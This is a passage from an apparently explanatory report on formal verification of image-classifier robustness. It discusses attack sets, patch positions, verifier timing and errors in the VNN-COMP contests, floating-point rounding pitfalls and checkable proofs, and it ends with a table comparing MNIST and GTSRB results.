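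The jump also makes attacks harder to find. The sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient gives projected gradient descent no direction in which to change a pixel unless the attacker substitutes a smoother function. This may be why the tools found such different numbers of attacks.

### The attack set, the positions and the image size

**Which images does the attack allow?** The contest defines each attack set as a box of real numbers, so an attack may set a pixel to 127.4. A stored image has only whole grey levels, so a radius of 1 leaves at most three choices per pixel. A proof for the box also covers every stored image in it. But an attack that uses fractional values may stop working after rounding, so "attack found" does not always mean that an ordinary image file could fool the network.

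**Does a patch result cover every position?** A success rate for single positions can be much too optimistic as an estimate for all positions, as the 97% and 81% of Fischer and colleagues showed. The 70% completion rate of PREMAP2 on convolutional GTSRB networks, for instance, is for one random position per case. Testing a few more positions can still often miss weak spots. If a patch works at 10 of the 729 positions, a test of 20 random positions misses all 10 about three times in four.

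**The meaning of a result depends on the size of the image when it reached the network.** "Five grey levels on GTSRB" can mean changes to 2,700 pixel values at 30 by 30 or 12,288 at 64 by 64. Patch results need even more care. If a program shrinks a photograph from 240 by 240 pixels to 30 by 30 by averaging each 8 by 8 block, a sticker 48 pixels wide in the photograph covers exactly six new pixels across when it lines up with the blocks. Otherwise it touches seven, and a proof for 6 by 6 patches would not cover it.

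### The network and the test images

**How large and how accurate is the network?** A proof rate means little without the network's accuracy. Postovan and Eraşcu (2023), in *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, found only one earlier paper on verifying traffic-sign networks. That paper used parts of GTSRB and fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, but did not state their accuracy. The contest's vision transformers label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

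The number of weights can also be misleading. The largest traffic-sign network has 1.78 million weights, but at one bit each they take up about 0.22 megabytes, compared with 7.1 megabytes at the usual 32 bits.

**How did the researchers choose the images?** On Kaulen's benchmark of networks trained for verification, α,β-CROWN decided 95% of the 60,000 cases in the full test sets with a limit of 1,000 seconds. For the contest, Kaulen picked 60 cases and included many slow ones: 30% had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and another 30% had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of this selection under a shorter limit, but only the full test sets give a certified accuracy.

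The traffic-sign benchmark uses a small sample. Even if half of all signs were robust for some network, three random signs would all be attackable one time in eight. Some of the signs may also have been misclassified before any alteration, which already counts as an attack. At 81.5% accuracy, three random images include at least one such sign 46% of the time.

### Time, undecided cases and the best attack

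Whether a verifier decides a case can depend on how long it runs and on what hardware. A case left undecided after 480 seconds might be solved in an hour, or it might need far more time than is practical. The latter may be true of the redesigned traffic signs, since α,β-CROWN spent ten minutes on each without an answer.

Times per image can mislead when one tool uses a graphics processor (GPU) and another does not. König (2025) points out in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that a GPU-based verifier uses the whole processor for one image, while a CPU-based one can run a separate image on every core. For example, a CPU tool that needs ten minutes per image would finish 64 images in ten minutes on 64 cores. A GPU tool that needs 20 seconds per image would be 30 times faster on a single image but would take about 21 minutes for all 64.

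Tuning also affects contest results, because developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their settings, while an ordinary user will probably run the tool with its defaults. König therefore tested eight verifiers with default settings on 79 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Totals also hid large differences between tools. On the MNIST networks with ReLUs, 1,913 of 2,500 cases were solved by at least one of the five CPU tools, but only 42 by all five.

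**What happened to the undecided cases?** Suppose a verifier proves 40 of 100 correctly labelled signs robust, finds attacks on 30 and runs out of time on 30. An author could report any of these figures:

- 40% certified
- 57% robust among the decided cases
- 70% solved
- 70% with no known attack

Only the first is a guarantee for the whole set. "Solved" is especially unhelpful because it includes cases where a tool found an attack. On König's CIFAR-10 ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, the GPU tools together solved 95% of the cases but proved robustness in only 4% of them.

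**How strong was the best attack?** A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is, as the traffic-sign cases from 2026 show. PyRAT found an attack in one of the 45 cases, so on its results alone up to 44 might have been robust. On the same networks and images, Vibecheck's results lower this limit to 23, and α,β-CROWN's lower it to nine.

### When the verifier is wrong

These checks are of little use if the verifier gives false answers. The contests have exposed many errors. Tools lose points both for reporting a false proof and for reporting an attack without supplying a valid one, and the published error counts combine the two.

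*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* lists 403 such errors for Marabou, 281 for NeuralSAT and 101 for CORA. Many probably came from faulty attack files. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, for example, NeuralSAT gave 138 proofs, almost as many as the best tools, but received 46 penalties and no credit for any attack. In 2026 a new tool, Agate, received 955 penalties, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that writes out attacks.

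NeuralSAT received 35 penalties in the 2023 contest. According to a footnote in the contest report, they all came from misread constraints in a benchmark about computer systems. But the detailed results list all 35 under the traffic sign benchmark, and the penalties there are unexplained.

False proofs are harder to expose than faulty attacks. In a 2025 contest, a tool called NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark with 190 proofs in 200 cases. The organisers then rescored the results, accepting attacks that missed the target by no more than a millionth. Nineteen of NNV's proofs conflicted with an attack, and it fell to last place. On the contest's version of SoundnessBench, the rescoring penalised all 18 of CORA's proofs and all 12 of NeuralSAT's. α,β-CROWN had reported attacks in all 50 cases, so the proofs were probably wrong.

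Some benchmarks are unlikely to expose a false proof. The vision-transformer benchmark's creators removed the images on which they could find an attack, so tools had little chance of contradicting one another's proofs. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but Marabou had the same perfect score in 2023, before the fault in its results became known, and ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

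### Rounding

The organisers added the second scoring in 2025 because of rounding differences. They had found that the same attack could succeed on one machine and fail on another. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In a binarised network, a tiny rounding difference can flip a neuron from −1 to +1.

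An attacker can exploit such differences. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a search that finds images on which a complete verifier's guarantee fails. For the incomplete verifier CROWN, the attack also required changing the network. Szász and colleagues built networks that misled every verifier they tested. They argue that a guarantee for the deployed network takes much more computation than one that assumes exact arithmetic.

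One remedy for rounding error is to use networks whose arithmetic is exact. The smallest traffic-sign network has only binary weights, so with whole-number pixels all its sums are whole numbers below about a million. A 32-bit floating-point number represents every whole number up to 16.7 million exactly, so the order of addition cannot change the label. Another remedy is to make the verifier allow for rounding in its own calculations, as PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU.

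Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for attacks in the 2026 contest. The attacked image must lie within the permitted set, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the result misses the target by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the attack cannot count against another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore both earn points for contradictory answers in a borderline case.

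### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can make its proofs checkable by writing down the steps. In the two-neuron example from the section on l-infinity proofs, it has to show that the rival's score y stays below 2.5. When the sum neuron is off, the linear bound is

y ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1.

The inputs satisfy x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1. Multiplying each by ½ and adding both to the bound gives y ≤ 2. The verifier needs to record only the case and the two multipliers. A separate checker then repeats the addition for this case, using exact fractions if necessary, does the same for the other cases, and confirms that no case is missing. The verifier may take hours to find the right cases, but the checker doesn't have to search for them. The checker can also be a much smaller program, with fewer places for bugs.

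Few verifiers produce such proofs so far, and the proofs can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to remove unnecessary steps. The best of them shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

Many verifiers first replace the network with a simpler one, but existing proof-producing tools do not cover this step. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts, using Marabou and CORA. One part shows that the simpler network is safe, and the other shows that it allows for everything the original network can do.

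Researchers can also verify the verification software. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of a verifier called VeRAPAk, using Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. Earlier work used the Imandra reasoning system to build a certified checker for proofs produced by another verifier, Marabou. That checker must be run on each result, while the Dafny proof covers every run of the component but not the rest of VeRAPAk.

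A simpler safeguard is to run the network on sample images and check that every neuron stays within the range the tool computed for it. ACT includes such a test, which can expose errors but cannot rule them out. The contest's organisers describe mandatory checkable proofs as a long-term goal, so for now, accepting a "proved" result in the contest tables means trusting the tool that produced it.

### The results side by side

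The table compares the main MNIST and GTSRB results. Patches may have any content unless the table gives a limit, and times are per image unless stated otherwise. A dash means the column does not apply or there is no comparable time.

| Result | Attack set | Positions covered | Network | Kind of guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Tjeng | l-infinity, 0.1 | – | Trained for easier verification | Proof or attack for every image | – |
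| MNIST, Gowal | l-infinity, 0.3 | – | Interval-trained | Proof, 91.8% | A few network runs |
| MNIST, Mao | l-infinity, 0.1 | – | CNN7, adversarially trained | Proof, 0 of 10 | 1,000 s limit |
| MNIST, Melis | l-infinity, 0.1 | – | CNN7, AD-CERT | Proof, 98.5% | – |
| MNIST, König | l-infinity, 0.012 | – | 25 ReLU networks | Proof, 87% of cases | – |
| MNIST, Zhang | l-infinity, 0.09 | – | Fully connected | Estimated coverage, 75% | 366 s |
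| MNIST, Chiang | 2 × 2 patch | All 729 | Interval-trained | Proof, 91.6% | 729 interval passes |
| MNIST, Fischer | 2 × 2 patch | All 729 | 7 layers of 200 neurons | Proof, 81.0% | 1.1 s |
| MNIST and clothing, Deng | Any 4 pixels | All sets of 4 | Up to about 4,500 neurons | Proof, 98.8% of selected cases | 30 min limit |
| MNIST, Guo | 5 × 5 patch, change up to 0.05 | All, including between pixels | 600 ReLUs | Proof, 25 of 30 | 2–6 min |
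| MNIST, Nakagawa | One 2 × 2 cell, length up to 0.10 | 196 fixed cells | 2 layers of 20 neurons | Proof against one rival class, 91% | – |
| GTSRB, Ladner | l-infinity, 1–15 grey levels | – | Binarised, 0.9–1.8 million weights | No proofs, attacks in 36 of 45 cases | 480 s limit |
| GTSRB, Guo | 5 × 5 patch, change up to 0.05 | All, including between pixels | 343 ReLUs | Proof, 12 of 21 | 2–6 min |
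| GTSRB, Björklund | 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 patch | One at random | Convolutional, 33,664 ReLUs | Estimated coverage of 90% in 70% of cases | 204 s on average |
| GTSRB, Saxena | Patch covering 2.4% | All | ResNet-50 with masks | Proof for network plus masks, 60.0% | Up to 666 network runs |
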